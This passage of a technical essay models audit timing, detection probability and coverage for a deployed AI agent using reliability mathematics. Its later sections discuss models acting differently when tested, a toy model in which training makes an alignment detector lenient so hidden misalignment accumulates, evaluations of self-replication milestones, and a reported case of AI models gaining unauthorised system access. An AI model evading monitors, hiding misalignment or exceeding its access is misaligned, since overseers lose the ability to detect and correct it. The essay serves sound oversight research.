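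Auditing once a quarter, on a secret day chosen uniformly at random within the quarter, adds less failure risk than the unpredictable timing might suggest. Successive audits could be a day or nearly six months apart, but most gaps are near three months, and their coefficient of variation (CV) is about 0.41. Under this schedule, the expected number of failures is 0.033 a year.

| Schedule, with an average gap of three months | CV | Mean months since last reset | Expected failures per year, long run |
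|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly three months apart | 0 | 1.5 | 0.030 |
| One random day in each quarter | 0.41 | 1.75 | 0.033 |
| Slipping by a typical month and a half | 0.5 | 1.875 | 0.0345 |
| Memoryless | 1 | 3 | 0.048 |
| Bursts of audits and long silences | 2.24 | 9 | 0.120 |

The last row uses an example from Pal and colleagues, a Weibull distribution whose standard deviation is √5 times its mean. Their formula gives a mean wait of three times the mean gap. The paper prints 1.6 times because it uses CV where the formula has CV². A shop with audits this uneven would expect more failures in a typical year than the 0.084 expected in a first year with no audits. The comparison is slightly unfair because the audited agent has been running for a long time and the unaudited one is new. An agent that was never audited would do worse still in its second year.

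This also shows that the memoryless schedule is not the worst possible. Eliazar and Reuveni note in *Mean-performance of sharp restart I* (2020) that, for a given mean, exponential gaps are the most random, in the sense of having the highest entropy, and fixed gaps are the least random. But randomness adds risk through occasional very long gaps, and some distributions with lower entropy produce more of them.

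### How the penalty depends on the shape of the hazard

If the hazard rises linearly, an analyst needs only the mean age. Hazards with other shapes give more or less weight to long gaps. To compare them, let the cumulative hazard be H(u) = auᵏ, so the hazard is aku^(k−1). The hazard falls over time if k < 1, stays constant if k = 1, and rises if k > 1.

Under a fixed schedule, the long-run rate is H(τ)/τ = aτ^(k−1). Under a memoryless schedule, it is the average of H over exponential gaps, divided by τ. The average of xᵏ for an exponential gap with mean τ is Γ(k+1)τᵏ, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole: Γ(k+1) = k! when k is whole. The memoryless rate is therefore

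Γ(k+1) × aτ^(k−1),

which is Γ(k+1) times the fixed rate, whatever the values of a and τ. The same factor appears in Nakagawa and Zhao (2013), in *Comparisons of Replacement Policies with Constant and Random Times*, who compare replacing machine parts at planned times with replacing them at random ones.

| k | Hazard after a reset | Memoryless rate divided by fixed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls, steeply at first | 0.89 |
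| 1 | Constant | 1 |
| 2 | Rises in a straight line | 2 |
| 3 | Rises with the square of time | 6 |

The example system combines the k = 1 and k = 2 cases. Background risk causes 0.012 failures a year under either schedule, while drift causes 0.018 under the fixed schedule and 0.036 under the memoryless one. In total, the memoryless schedule has 1.6 times as many failures as the fixed one. This ratio would be close to 1 for a system that hardly drifted and close to 2 for one with almost no background risk.

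The sixfold penalty at k = 3 comes almost entirely from rare long gaps. With a mean gap of three months, one gap in twenty lasts nine months or more, and at k = 3 a nine-month gap produces 27 times as many failures as a three-month one. The penalty therefore depends heavily on whether the hazard keeps accelerating that long after a reset, and an operator who audits every three months has no data on this.

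The example system's straight-line hazard is also an assumption. Under the sudden-step model described earlier, whose hazard climbs towards a ceiling, the fixed schedule gives 0.030 failures a year and the memoryless one gives 0.046. The ceiling therefore makes little difference at this audit rate, and the penalty for random timing is nearly the same whether the agent drifts steadily or goes bad all at once.

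### Exact mean times to failure

When counting stops at the first failure, there is an exact formula for the average time it takes to arrive. It comes from Pal and Reuveni (2016), in *First Passage Under Restart*, a general treatment of processes that somebody or something keeps restarting. Let T be the time to failure of an agent that nobody resets, and let R be the gap until the next audit. If T is shorter than R, the agent fails at T. Otherwise the audit resets it at R, and the wait begins again. The mean time to failure, m, therefore satisfies

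m = E[min(T, R)] + Pr(R ≤ T) × m,

where E denotes an average. The first term is the time the agent spends before either a failure or an audit. The second is the chance that the audit comes first, multiplied by the average wait that then remains, which is m again because the reset is perfect. Solving for m gives

m = E[min(T, R)] / Pr(T < R).

In words, the mean time to failure is the average length of an attempt divided by the chance that an attempt ends in failure. For a fixed schedule, the numerator is the integral of S(u) from 0 to τ and the denominator is 1 − S(τ). For a memoryless schedule with audit rate r = 1/τ, the formula becomes

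m = (1 − L(r)) / (r L(r)),

where L(r) is the average of exp(−rT). This is also the probability that a failure comes before the next audit.

Under the fixed schedule, the example system has a 0.747% chance of failing in each interval, and an attempt lasts 2.991 months on average, slightly less than three because a few end early. The mean time to failure is 400 months, or about 33 years. Under the memoryless schedule, the chance of failing before the next audit is 1.168%, an attempt lasts 2.965 months on average, and the mean time to failure is 254 months, or about 21 years. Without audits, the mean time to failure is 39 months.

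The approximate rates of 0.0025 and 0.004 per month imply mean times of 400 and 250 months. The approximation is almost exact for the fixed schedule and 1.5% too pessimistic for the memoryless one. The error is larger for the memoryless schedule because some gaps are long enough that a second failure could realistically occur, and the exact formula counts only the first.

A refund agent won't run unchanged for 33 years, so these figures are best read as another way of stating the yearly risk. Because the example system's hazard keeps rising between resets, even randomly timed resets, averaging four a year, extend its mean time to failure more than sixfold.

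### Why the best schedule is not random

Suppose each reset costs c, each failure costs f, and the goal is the lowest average cost per month. Nakagawa and Zhao give a short proof that no random schedule can beat the best fixed one, and they trace the proof to a 1965 textbook by Barlow and Proschan.

A gap of x months has an expected cost of Q(x) = c + fH(x). Over many gaps, the cost per month is the average of Q(x) divided by the average of x. Now look at fixed schedules only. An interval of exactly x months costs Q(x)/x per month. Let T be the interval that makes this as small as possible, and let q be the cost per month at T. Then for every x,

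Q(x) ≥ qx.

If the gaps are random, Q(x) is still at least qx for each gap x, so the average of Q(x) is at least q times the average of x. Dividing by the average of x gives the random schedule's cost per month, which is therefore at least q, the monthly cost of the fixed interval T.

The proof holds for a hazard of any shape, whether it rises, falls or does both, as long as a best interval exists. If it is best never to reset the system, the best fixed interval is infinite, and random resets still cannot improve on it.

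However, the theorem compares a random schedule with the best fixed interval, which may be much longer or shorter than the random schedule's average gap. It therefore doesn't show that fixed audits every three months beat random audits averaging three months. That comparison depends on the hazard. If the hazard rises, H curves upwards, so lengthening one gap adds more failures than shortening another by the same amount saves, as in the example with gaps of one and five months. By Jensen's inequality, the average of H(x) is then at least H of the average gap, and fixed spacing is better. If the hazard falls, H curves the other way, and random spacing is better at the same average gap. With k = 0.5, for instance, memoryless resets cause 11% fewer failures than fixed resets at the same average rate. The theorem still holds in that case because the best fixed interval is infinite, and never resetting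 the agent causes fewer failures than either schedule.

Pal and Reuveni prove a matching theorem for the mean time to failure. Under a random schedule, the mean is a weighted average of the means that fixed schedules would produce. The weight on each interval is proportional to how often a gap of that length occurs, multiplied by the chance of failing within it. A weighted average cannot lie outside the range of its values, so some fixed interval does at least as well as the random schedule. Pal and Reuveni wanted a search or a chemical reaction to finish sooner, while an auditor wants failure to come later, but the argument works in both directions, as Eliazar and Reuveni state. Unless resets cost something, a shorter interval is always better for the example system, and the mean time to failure approaches 1/h(0), or 1,000 months, as the interval shrinks.

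The theorem for mean times assumes that every reset gives the process a fresh start. Evans and Ray studied what happens when something unknown stays the same across resets. Their example is a search for lost keys, in which the searcher wanders at random and occasionally returns to where the keys ought to be. The keys do not move. If the searcher knew the distance to the keys, restarting at a well-chosen fixed interval would find them soonest on average. If the distance is unknown and could be large (its distribution has an exponential or heavier tail), random restarts do better. With a fixed interval, the searcher almost never has time to reach distant keys, so the mean search time is infinite, whereas a random schedule occasionally leaves a long enough gap. If a new distance were drawn at every restart, fixed restarts would again be best.

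If a failure requires a long uninterrupted stretch of drift, of unknown length, the long gaps in a random schedule give it time to occur. Evans and Ray's result limits the theorem, but it favours fixed resets for an auditor, who hopes the agent never fails. The cost theorem also holds when the hazard is unknown. An auditor unsure which of several hazard curves the agent has can average the corresponding H curves, put the average into Q(x), and repeat the proof line by line.

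### How cheap random resets must be

Random resets can still be worth having if they cost less than fixed ones, for example because engineers can wait for a quiet moment instead of interrupting the agent's work. Nakagawa and Zhao calculated how much cheaper they would have to be. For H(u) = auᵏ, with k above 1 and each schedule set to its own best average interval, the two cost the same when

cost of a random reset / cost of a fixed reset = Γ(k+1)^(−1/(k−1)).

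The ratio is 0.50 for k = 2, 0.41 for k = 3 and 0.35 for k = 4. It does not depend on a or on how expensive failures are.

When k = 2, random timing doubles the failures caused by drift at any given average gap. Halving the average gap reverses this increase but requires twice as many resets, so the total cost is the same only if each reset costs half as much. This also holds for the example system, because its background danger adds the same cost under every schedule. If a planned reset costs the shop €1,000, random timing saves money only if each randomly timed reset costs less than €500.

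The calculation changes if every failure also triggers a full reset, as a serious incident might. A failure then restarts the clock, which cuts short some of the long gaps between audits. For one lifetime distribution with a hazard that rises and levels off, Nakagawa and Zhao find that memoryless audits break even when each costs a little over 60% as much as an audit on a fixed schedule. Solving their equations again gives 52% to 60% over the same range of costs, which is still a large discount. The percentage is lower where resets cost least and failures are therefore rare. These figures include no benefit from surprise, because the agent in the model behaves the same whether or not it expects an audit.

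### When resets do harm

So far the hazard has been rising. Suppose instead that the agent is most dangerous just after a reset and then settles down, with H(u) = 0.004√u. If the shop does not reset it for a year, the expected number of failures is 0.0139. Resetting it every three months doubles that number to 0.0277, because the agent goes through its most dangerous period four times. Memoryless resets at the same average rate lead to slightly fewer expected failures than the fixed schedule, 0.0246 a year in the long run, because some of the gaps are long enough for the agent to settle.

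Nowlan and Heap, who studied airline maintenance, concluded that a policy based only on a maximum operating age would have "little or no effect on the failure rate", according to WBDG, an online guide for building engineers. Maintenance engineers had assumed that more frequent overhauls protected equipment better, and that the only difficulty was finding the right age limit. Nowlan and Heap's data came from United Airlines and showed six failure patterns. According to Reliamag's *The Six Failure Patterns*, the familiar bathtub curve was not the dominant one. In that pattern, an overhaul brings back the high early failure rate. AI agents may not follow any of these patterns, but the history is a good reason to check for a rising hazard before scheduling regular resets.

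A hazard can also rise and then fall, in which case the two schedules can have opposite effects. Eliazar and Reuveni show that this happens when the time to failure without resets has a standard deviation below its mean, μ, but the hazard of very old systems falls below 1/μ. Resets at a very long fixed interval then bring failure forward, while very infrequent resets at random times with a constant rate postpone it.

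The inspection paradox explains the difference. With a long fixed interval, audits reset only the few systems that have survived to a great age. These have passed the dangerous middle period and would last longer on average than a new system, so resetting them makes things worse. A rare random reset can come at any moment in a system's life, when the average time left is μ(1 + CV²)/2, where CV now refers to the time to failure. This is less than μ when CV is below 1, so the reset helps on average. By the theorem, a fixed schedule with a better interval would still match or beat the random one, so the danger is in choosing a long fixed interval because it seems cautious.

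Eliazar and Reuveni give a test, valid for hazards of any shape, of whether fixed resets help a system survive to a very distant date. Resets raise the chance of survival if the average hazard within an interval, H(τ)/τ, is lower than the level the hazard would eventually reach without resets, and reduce it if the average is higher. The test applies only to extreme survival times. When the hazard does not steadily rise or fall, resets can raise the mean time to failure while lowering the chance of lasting exceptionally long, or the reverse.

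Even with a rising hazard, a reset can do damage of its own, like the repairs in Zhang and Esposito's model. Rolling back a model can break the tools that depend on it, and clearing an agent's memory can remove corrections that the shop had come to rely on. Suppose each reset of the example system adds 0.003 expected failures, as many as the background danger causes in three months. The long-run rate under a fixed schedule is then

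(0.003 + H(τ))/τ = 0.003/τ + 0.001 + 0.0005τ per month.

The first term falls as resets become less frequent, and the last one rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at τ² = 0.003/0.0005 = 6, which gives an interval of about 2.4 months. The agent then has 0.0414 expected failures a year. Three-monthly resets are almost as good, at 0.042. Monthly and six-monthly resets both give 0.054, because monthly resets cause too many failures themselves and six-monthly resets allow too much drift.

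The same arithmetic applies to an agent that has a short burst of early bugs after every reset and then drifts slowly, provided the burst ends before the next audit and adds 0.003 failures in total. Under a memoryless schedule, the drift term doubles to 0.001τ, the best average gap falls to about 1.7 months, and the expected number of failures is 0.054 a year. If the hazard did not rise at all, resets would have no benefit to offset any harm they did, and the best interval would be infinite.

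## Hidden faults, missed drift and partial repair

When an audit leads to repairs rather than a full reset, the remaining risk depends on how long a fault can stay in the agent before an audit finds it.

Suppose an update leaves the refund agent willing to pay anyone who quotes an order number in an old format. Nothing goes wrong until somebody does. This is a hidden fault: a bad state that does no visible harm until circumstances call on the faulty behaviour or an audit finds it. Let such faults arrive at a constant rate λ of 0.02 per month, or one every 50 months on average. These are the bad events of the sudden-step model, in which a faulty agent has an extra hazard of 0.05 per month on top of the background 0.001. If the agent is faulty for a share x of the time, the expected number of serious failures a year is

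12 × (0.001 + 0.05x) = 0.012 + 0.6x.

As before, the shop corrects each individual mistake and lets the agent continue, so a failure does not remove the fault behind it.

### How long a fault stays hidden

Start with perfect audits, which find any fault present, and with repairs that take no time. On a fixed schedule, the chance that the agent is faulty u months after an audit is 1 − exp(−λu). Averaging this over an interval of length τ gives

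x = 1 − (1 − exp(−λτ))/(λτ),

which is close to λτ/2 when faults are rare. About λτ faults arrive in each interval, and each lasts half an interval on average because it is almost equally likely to arrive at any point. With audits every three months, the refund agent is faulty 2.9% of the time. The chance of a fault is zero just after an audit and 5.8% just before the next.

On a memoryless schedule, audits come at a constant rate μ = 1/τ. Sound agents become faulty at the rate λ, and auditors catch faulty ones at the rate μ. In the long run the two flows balance, so λ(1 − x) = μx and

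x = λ/(λ + μ).

This gives 5.7%, nearly twice the figure for the fixed schedule. Because of the inspection paradox, the average time from a fault to the next audit is three months under memoryless audits, compared with a month and a half under fixed ones. Expected failures are the same as in the sudden-step model with full resets, at 0.030 a year under fixed audits and 0.046 under memoryless ones. This is because faults arrive at a constant rate and are the agent's only problem, so repairing a fault makes the agent as good as new.

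*Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (2020) uses the exact fixed-schedule formula for "dormant" faults in safety equipment. In one of its examples, a sensor develops obvious faults five times as often as hidden ones. Engineers fix an obvious fault in eight hours on average, but they test for hidden ones only every two years. By the formula, hidden faults put the sensor out of action for more than 200 times as long as obvious ones do, because they go undetected until the next test.

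### Matching the averages

Ordinary Markov models describe a system that jumps between states at constant rates, so they can't represent an audit on a fixed date. Engineers often approximate such audits by assuming that repairs happen at a constant rate of 2/τ, where τ is the test interval. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Imperfect Proof-Testing* gives the mean downtime from a hidden fault as τ/2 plus any repair time, and a repair rate of 2/τ produces the same τ/2. For the refund agent, the matching repair rate μ is 0.67 per month, and λ/(λ + μ) gives the expected 2.9%.

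The matched model agrees with the real audit schedule only on the average chance of a fault. Its rate of 0.67 per month describes random audits every six weeks, twice as many as the shop pays for, so an analyst who uses it to compare fixed audits with random ones will find no difference. The model also keeps the chance of a fault flat at 2.9%, while the real chance climbs from zero to 5.8% between audits. In the model, 13.5% of faults last longer than three months, but perfect quarterly audits would catch every fault within that time. These differences can matter a great deal when harm requires several safeguards to fail together.

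Multiphase Markov models include each test at its actual date. Brissaud and Oliveira (2015), in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, explain that these models use constant rates only between tests and treat each test date as a separate step. For the refund agent, the calculation starts with the probabilities that the agent is sound or faulty just after an audit. Over the next three months, a sound agent has a 5.8% chance of becoming faulty. On the audit date, a "linking matrix" gives the probability of moving from each state to every other. If the audit is perfect, a faulty agent becomes sound with probability 1. If the audit finds only half of the faults, that probability is 0.5. The next interval starts from the resulting probabilities. With half the faults missed each time, the chance of a fault eventually settles at 5.5% just after an audit and 11.0% just before the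 next.

The matrix can also include harm from the audit itself. In *Optimization of periodic inspection time of sis*, Srivastav, de Azevedo Vale and colleagues use a multiphase model for safety equipment whose mechanical parts degrade with each test. But simpler methods are usually enough for calculating a plain average. Brissaud and Oliveira compared multiphase models with fault trees, simulations and approximate equations on six versions of a safety system, and all four methods gave very similar results.

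### Audits that miss faults

Let p be the detection probability, the chance that one audit finds a fault that is present, and suppose that each audit has a fresh chance of finding it. Auditors then need 1/p audits on average to find a fault. On a fixed schedule, the first of these comes half an interval after the fault arrives and each further one comes τ later, so the mean time a fault goes undetected is

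τ/2 + τ(1/p − 1) = τ(1/p − 1/2).

On a memoryless schedule, the mean wait for the first audit is also τ, so faults last τ/p on average. This is 1/(1 − p/2) times as long as under fixed audits. The ratio is 2 for perfect audits and approaches 1 as audits get worse, because the schedules differ only in the wait for the first audit.

| Detection probability, p | Mean months undetected, fixed | Mean months undetected, memoryless | Ratio | Share of time faulty, fixed | Share of time faulty, memoryless |
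|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| 0.8 | 2.25 | 3.75 | 1.67 | 4.3% | 7.0% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 1.33 | 8.3% | 10.7% |
| 0.2 | 13.5 | 15 | 1.11 | 21.3% | 23.1% |

A fixed schedule whose audits miss one fault in three does no better than a memoryless schedule whose audits miss none, since τ(1/p − 1/2) equals τ when p, the chance that an audit catches a fault, is two thirds. When p is 0.2, the choice of schedule hardly matters. The agent is then expected to have about 0.14 failures a year under fixed audits and 0.15 under memoryless ones, roughly five times as many as under fixed audits that miss nothing.

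### How detection depends on the number of tests

Where does p come from? Suppose a fault shows itself in a share f of test conversations, and the auditors run n independent conversations. All of them look normal with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so

p = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a fault shows in 1% of conversations, the probability of detecting it is 63% with 100 tests, 95% with 300 and 99% with 459. With 50 tests per audit, the probability is 39%, and the fault goes undetected for about six months on average under quarterly audits. With 300 tests, that average falls to 1.65 months, and adding more tests could shorten it by at most another 0.15 months.

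The formula applies to anything that auditors sample. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors select pieces of AI research and question the people responsible for them, who must answer without AI help. If a quarter of all pieces would fail this questioning, 17 independent audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure.

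Independence is a strong condition, though. Three hundred rewordings of one customer complaint are closer to one test than to 300. Auditors can also see a fault and not recognise it. Rausand and Lundteigen divide a test's ability to detect a failure into how fully the test reveals it and how reliable the result is. If reviewers recognise a faulty answer with probability r, each conversation exposes the fault with probability rf rather than f. With r = 0.5, the chance that 300 tests detect the fault falls from 95% to 78%.

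Raising f often takes less effort than raising n. If the auditors know roughly what might set off the fault and can write conversations that trigger it one time in ten, 29 tests give a 95% chance of detecting it. A model that detects signs of a test may behave differently than it does in use, which can lower p. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) finds in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

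Auditors who find nothing can turn the formula round. The largest f that would still give a clean result one time in twenty satisfies (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05. For small f, this makes f about −ln(0.05)/n, or very nearly

3/n.

Under the "rule of three", auditors who run 300 clean tests can rule out a fault rate above 1% at 95% confidence, because an agent with a higher rate would pass less than one time in twenty. An agent that handles a thousand conversations a month could pass and still mishandle ten every month. At that volume, the example system's background hazard of 0.001 serious failures a month equals one failure per million conversations. Showing that the rate is no higher would take about three million clean tests.

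### Clean results on tasks with several steps

Some dangerous behaviour takes several steps, such as acquiring computing power and then installing a working copy of the agent on it. Evaluators rarely see an agent complete such a task, so they divide it into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state before each one and record whether it passes. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines how much risk a record with no successes rules out once the agent can make many attempts.

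The agent's chance of completing the task depends on what it loses when an attempt fails. Let q be the chance of passing a milestone on one attempt, k the number of milestones and B the total number of attempts at individual milestones. If a failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs k successes in a row. Such a run could start at about B places, so the chance of completing the task is about Bqᵏ when that is small. If the agent keeps its progress, the k successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts, and the chance is about (Bq)ᵏ/k!.

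Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply the theory to a 2024 evaluation of Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra. On a task with four milestones, both models failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. If q is the same throughout, forty failures rule out a value above 8.8% at 97.5% confidence, since (1 − 0.088)⁴⁰ is about 1/40. At that confidence, if each failure erases all progress, the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, the chance stays below 1% for only ten attempts. The limit for an agent that saves notes and files between attempts is probably closer to ten than to 169.

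The gap widens as the number of attempts grows. To limit the chance of completion to one in 10,000 over a million attempts, auditors need about 1,200 clean runs if failures erase progress and 16 million if they don't.

These bounds assume that, whatever has happened before, the agent in use is never more likely to pass a milestone than it was from the auditors' prepared state. The audit does not test this assumption, and a shared cause can make it false. Suppose that in 5% of campaigns some circumstance lets the agent pass every milestone, and that in the rest it passes none. Tests from fresh starts would show a 5% success rate at each of two milestones, which suggests a 0.25% chance of passing both in two attempts, but the true chance is 5%. The assumption also fails if the agent gets better at the task over time.

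### Faults that no audit can find

If auditors rerun the same tests every quarter, they will find some faults every time and never find others, so it is too optimistic to assume that every audit has a fresh chance of detecting each fault. Coverage, C, is the share of possible faults that the audit can find at all. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that engineers also use the word for the probability of detecting a fault that is present. The same value can mean very different risks under the two definitions. If every quarterly audit has a 50% chance of finding each fault present, faults last 4.5 months on average. If the audits always find half of all faults and never find the rest, and a full overhaul every 36 months removes all remaining faults, the average is 9.75 months, because the undetectable half last 18 months on average.

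With an overhaul every L months and audits that never miss a fault they are able to find, the agent is faulty for a share of time of about

Cλτ/2 + (1 − C)λL/2.

If the shop's audits cover 90% of faults and the shop overhauls the agent every 36 months, covered faults contribute 2.7% and uncovered faults contribute 3.6%.

| Arrangement | From covered faults | From uncovered faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
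| Audit every 3 months, overhaul every 36, coverage 90% | 2.70% | 3.60% | 6.30% |
| Audit monthly | 0.90% | 3.60% | 4.50% |
| Overhaul every 18 months | 2.70% | 1.80% | 4.50% |
| Raise coverage to 95% | 2.85% | 1.80% | 4.65% |

Monthly audits would add 24 audits over three years and achieve no more than one extra overhaul would. Even continuous auditing would leave the agent faulty 3.6% of the time. Uncovered faults account for most of the faulty time whenever C is below L/(L + τ), a threshold of 92% here. A faulty agent in the example causes a serious failure after 20 months on average. If the shop traced each failure to its underlying fault and fixed it, the time the agent spends faulty because of uncovered faults would fall to about 2.1%.

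Process plants face the same problem on a longer timescale. Gabriel, Hildebrandt and Menck (2016) argue in *PFD Calculation Considering Imperfect Proof Tests* that assuming tests reveal every hidden fault is too optimistic for many applications, since a realistic test could mean deliberately upsetting a chemical process. Plants typically test their safety devices every one to three years but fully renew them only every 15 to 20. Gabriel and colleagues add that manufacturers seldom publish data on test coverage, especially for valves.

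GPT-4o's sycophancy was an uncovered fault, since OpenAI's launch tests did not measure it. Searches of past records can also have gaps. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and reported three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts from evaluations that also turned out to have internet access. When staff came across that set in August, they found a fourth incident, from January. Searching the original 141,000 transcripts again could not have found it. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

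*Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer, 2010) shows how an operator can estimate coverage from the records of two types of test. In its worked example, oxygen sensors get a quick check after three, six and nine months and a full test after twelve. Over 96 sensor-years, the quick checks find 16 faults and the full tests find 35. Since the quick checks cover only nine months of each year, a full year of them would have found about 21 of the 51 faults, so their coverage is 0.42.

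A shop could do the same with quarterly audits and a yearly overhaul, but it would struggle to collect the data. At 0.02 faults per agent per month, observing 51 faults would take 2,550 agent-months, or a year's records from more than 200 similar agents. The method also needs a full test that finds every fault, which doesn't exist for AI agents. Auditors can only estimate coverage relative to the most thorough examination they can do, so their estimate is too high if that examination also misses faults.

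Uneven spacing works better in the sensor example, where Brissaud and colleagues cut the average risk by about 10% by moving the quick checks to 4.8, 7.8 and 10.1 months. This works because the system fails only when at least five of its six sensors have failed, which is most likely late in the year, after faults that the quick checks miss have accumulated. For a single agent, evenly spaced checks are still best.

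### Resets that leave some drift behind

Gradual drift can also survive an audit, as when a model rollback leaves the refund agent's notes in place. Suppose that each audit leaves a share r of the accumulated drift, and let v be the drift that remains just after an audit, counted in months' worth. By the next audit it has grown to v + τ, and the audit cuts it to r(v + τ). The level stops changing when v = r(v + τ), which gives

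v = rτ/(1 − r).

If the example system's quarterly audits each remove half of the accumulated drift, v settles at three months' worth. The hazard then climbs from 0.004 to 0.007 per month in every interval, instead of from 0.001 to 0.004 with full resets. An agent that starts with no drift has 1.5 months' worth after its first audit, 2.25 after its second and 2.625 after its third, as each audit halves the gap to three months. Its expected failures are 0.049 in the first year and eventually settle at 0.066 a year, compared with 0.030 a year if every audit were a full reset.

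The average drift over an interval is v + τ/2 = τ(1/(1 − r) − 1/2), which is the formula for the mean time a fault goes undetected with 1 − r in place of p. Removing half of the drift at every audit therefore gives the same average hazard as finding each piece of drift with probability one half and removing it completely. On a memoryless schedule the average is τ/(1 − r), and the example system has 0.084 expected failures a year.

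The drift settles only because each audit removes part of all the accumulated drift. Suppose instead that half of all new drift comes from the model, which the auditors roll back completely, and half from the agent's notes, which nobody clears. After the first audit, this agent also has 1.5 months' worth of drift left, so its hazard is the same as the settling agent's. But the drift from the notes keeps growing. Its hazard just after an audit is 0.007 at one year, the highest rate the settling agent ever reaches, and 0.013 at two years. Auditors can distinguish the two patterns by measuring the agent after several successive audits, but not after the first alone.

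### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

Repeated audits also affect which faults remain. In the example with 90% coverage, uncovered faults are a tenth of those that arise but account for more than half of the time the agent spends faulty, because engineers keep removing the others. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) examine a broader claim about this kind of selection, which they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an AI system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers select for alignment throughout, as long as their measures of it are fixed and unreliable.

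In the selection argument, updates and growing memories change AI agents in unplanned ways. Developers correct the misalignment they can detect, but the corrected agents keep changing and eventually drift again. Agents whose misalignment escapes detection are never corrected, so their share grows. In the terms used above, C is below 1 and nobody ever carries out a full overhaul.

Correction may also make detection worse. Clymer and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which training adjusts four numbers, one of which is the bias of a detector that measures alignment. Whenever the detector reports a problem, training lowers the reported misalignment partly by improving alignment and partly by making the detector more lenient. Over many steps, the detector increasingly overestimates alignment, and real misalignment builds up unnoticed. However, if evading the detector reduces the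 system's capability enough, this doesn't happen and the system stays aligned.

The paper raises an objection to its own hypothesis. Misalignment that stays hidden from every detector is also a very particular condition, so it is unclear why random changes should lead towards it rather than away from it. The hypothesis requires that there be far more ways for a system to be covertly misaligned than aligned, that training not block the path between the two, and that systems tend to end up covertly misaligned whatever their starting point. Its authors knew of no tests of any of these claims.

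Clymer and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents, all aligned at first, to see how fast drift might be. Each agent has its own probability of becoming misaligned at each step, and its misalignment is either always or never detectable. At every step, the simulation removes the agents whose misalignment is detectable. Their replacements start out aligned and take their drift probability and detectability from values in the current population.

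The aligned share of the population fell with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it lost about as much between steps 40 and 80 as between steps 20 and 40. Agents that drift quickly are soon detected and removed, which leaves a population of slow drifters. When Clymer and colleagues made very slow drifters rarer in the starting population, much more undetectable misalignment built up before the decline levelled off. The slowdown requires replacements that resemble the survivors. An operator that keeps restoring the same approved version of one agent restores the same tendency to drift, so λ stays the same.

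The paper's own experiments were inconclusive. In one, Llama 3 70B, which rarely chose illegal ways of gaining power, was trained further on ordinary instructions that neither rewarded nor discouraged such behaviour. Its behaviour hardly changed when it was then tested on emails that offered a choice between obeying the law and protecting itself. GPT-4o-mini drifted more under similar training, but its misalignment rose and then fell again, which the hypothesis does not predict. Both experiments studied drift without selection for alignment, so neither tests the bolder claim that drift overcomes such selection.

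Clymer and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current AI agents. They note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's written reasoning appears mostly benign, even though the model was not trained to be harmless or honest. Most of the misalignment they had seen looked like a character from the training data or a habit that training had rewarded, rather than a goal that a model had arrived at by chance. They expect drift to be absent or too slow to matter, but leave open that more capable systems could drift faster and hide it better.

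Redwood Research, which published their essay, has since become more worried about how AI systems change after release. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that an AI with largely benign initial motivations can develop dangerous ones during deployment, and that these can become widespread. The post calls this the most plausible way for AI systems to become consistently adversarial in the near future. If that is right, an alignment assessment before release cannot measure λ for this kind of fault, because the process that produces it has not yet begun.

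## How averages over audits misstate the risk

The shop that runs the refund agent has no hazard curve, only a few audit results a year and perhaps a log of incidents. Anyone who wants a single risk figure will average these data. The average is sometimes exactly right, but it can also be wrong by a factor of two or more, in a direction that depends on what went into it.

### When an average is enough

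Suppose auditors reset one system every τ months, and let h̄ = H(τ)/τ be its average hazard over an interval. Over n whole intervals its cumulative hazard is nH(τ), so its chance of getting through without a failure is

exp(−nH(τ)) = exp(−h̄ × nτ).

How the hazard is distributed within each quarter does not affect the yearly risk here. The example system's yearly risk would still be 2.96% if its hazard were zero for the first two months of every quarter and 0.0075 per month in the third.

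The average hazard overstates expected failures over a period that ends partway through an interval, because the hazard since the last reset has averaged less than it does over a full interval. For a hazard of a + bu, the error never exceeds bτ²/8 expected failures, however many intervals came before. That limit is 0.0011 for the example system, which hardly matters over several years but matters more over the first six weeks after a reset, when the average hazard gives 0.0038 expected failures and the true figure is 0.0026.

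### Readings from one point in the interval

The average h̄ covers every day of the interval, but auditors measure the hazard only when they visit. In the example system, an exact measurement just after a reset would give 0.001 per month, or 0.012 failures a year. One just before a reset would give 0.004 per month, or 0.048 a year. The true figure is 0.030, so the estimate could be 60% too low or 60% too high depending only on when the auditors measure. The error grows with the interval between audits. If audits were six months apart, a measurement just after a reset would still give 0.012 failures a year, while the true figure would be 0.048.

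Averages over audits probably understate the risk more often than they overstate it, since a company has good reason to file the results its system achieved after engineers fixed it. Testing after each release has a similar weakness. Zhang and Esposito point out that a firm knows its releases in advance and can routinely run a batch of evaluations after each one. This is a good way to catch a bad release, but a record made up only of such batches would miss the weeks between releases, when most of the changes in their interviewing agent's scores occurred. They therefore advise firms to base the interval between evaluations on the changes in scores that the firm's change log does not explain.

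Auditors can remove most of the error by testing before and after the reset at each visit and averaging the two results. This average is exact for a hazard that rises in a straight line and about 2% too low for the sudden-step model of the refund agent. It is less accurate when drift accelerates. If the hazard grows with the square of time since the reset, the average is 50% too high, and a single reading halfway between audits is 25% too low.

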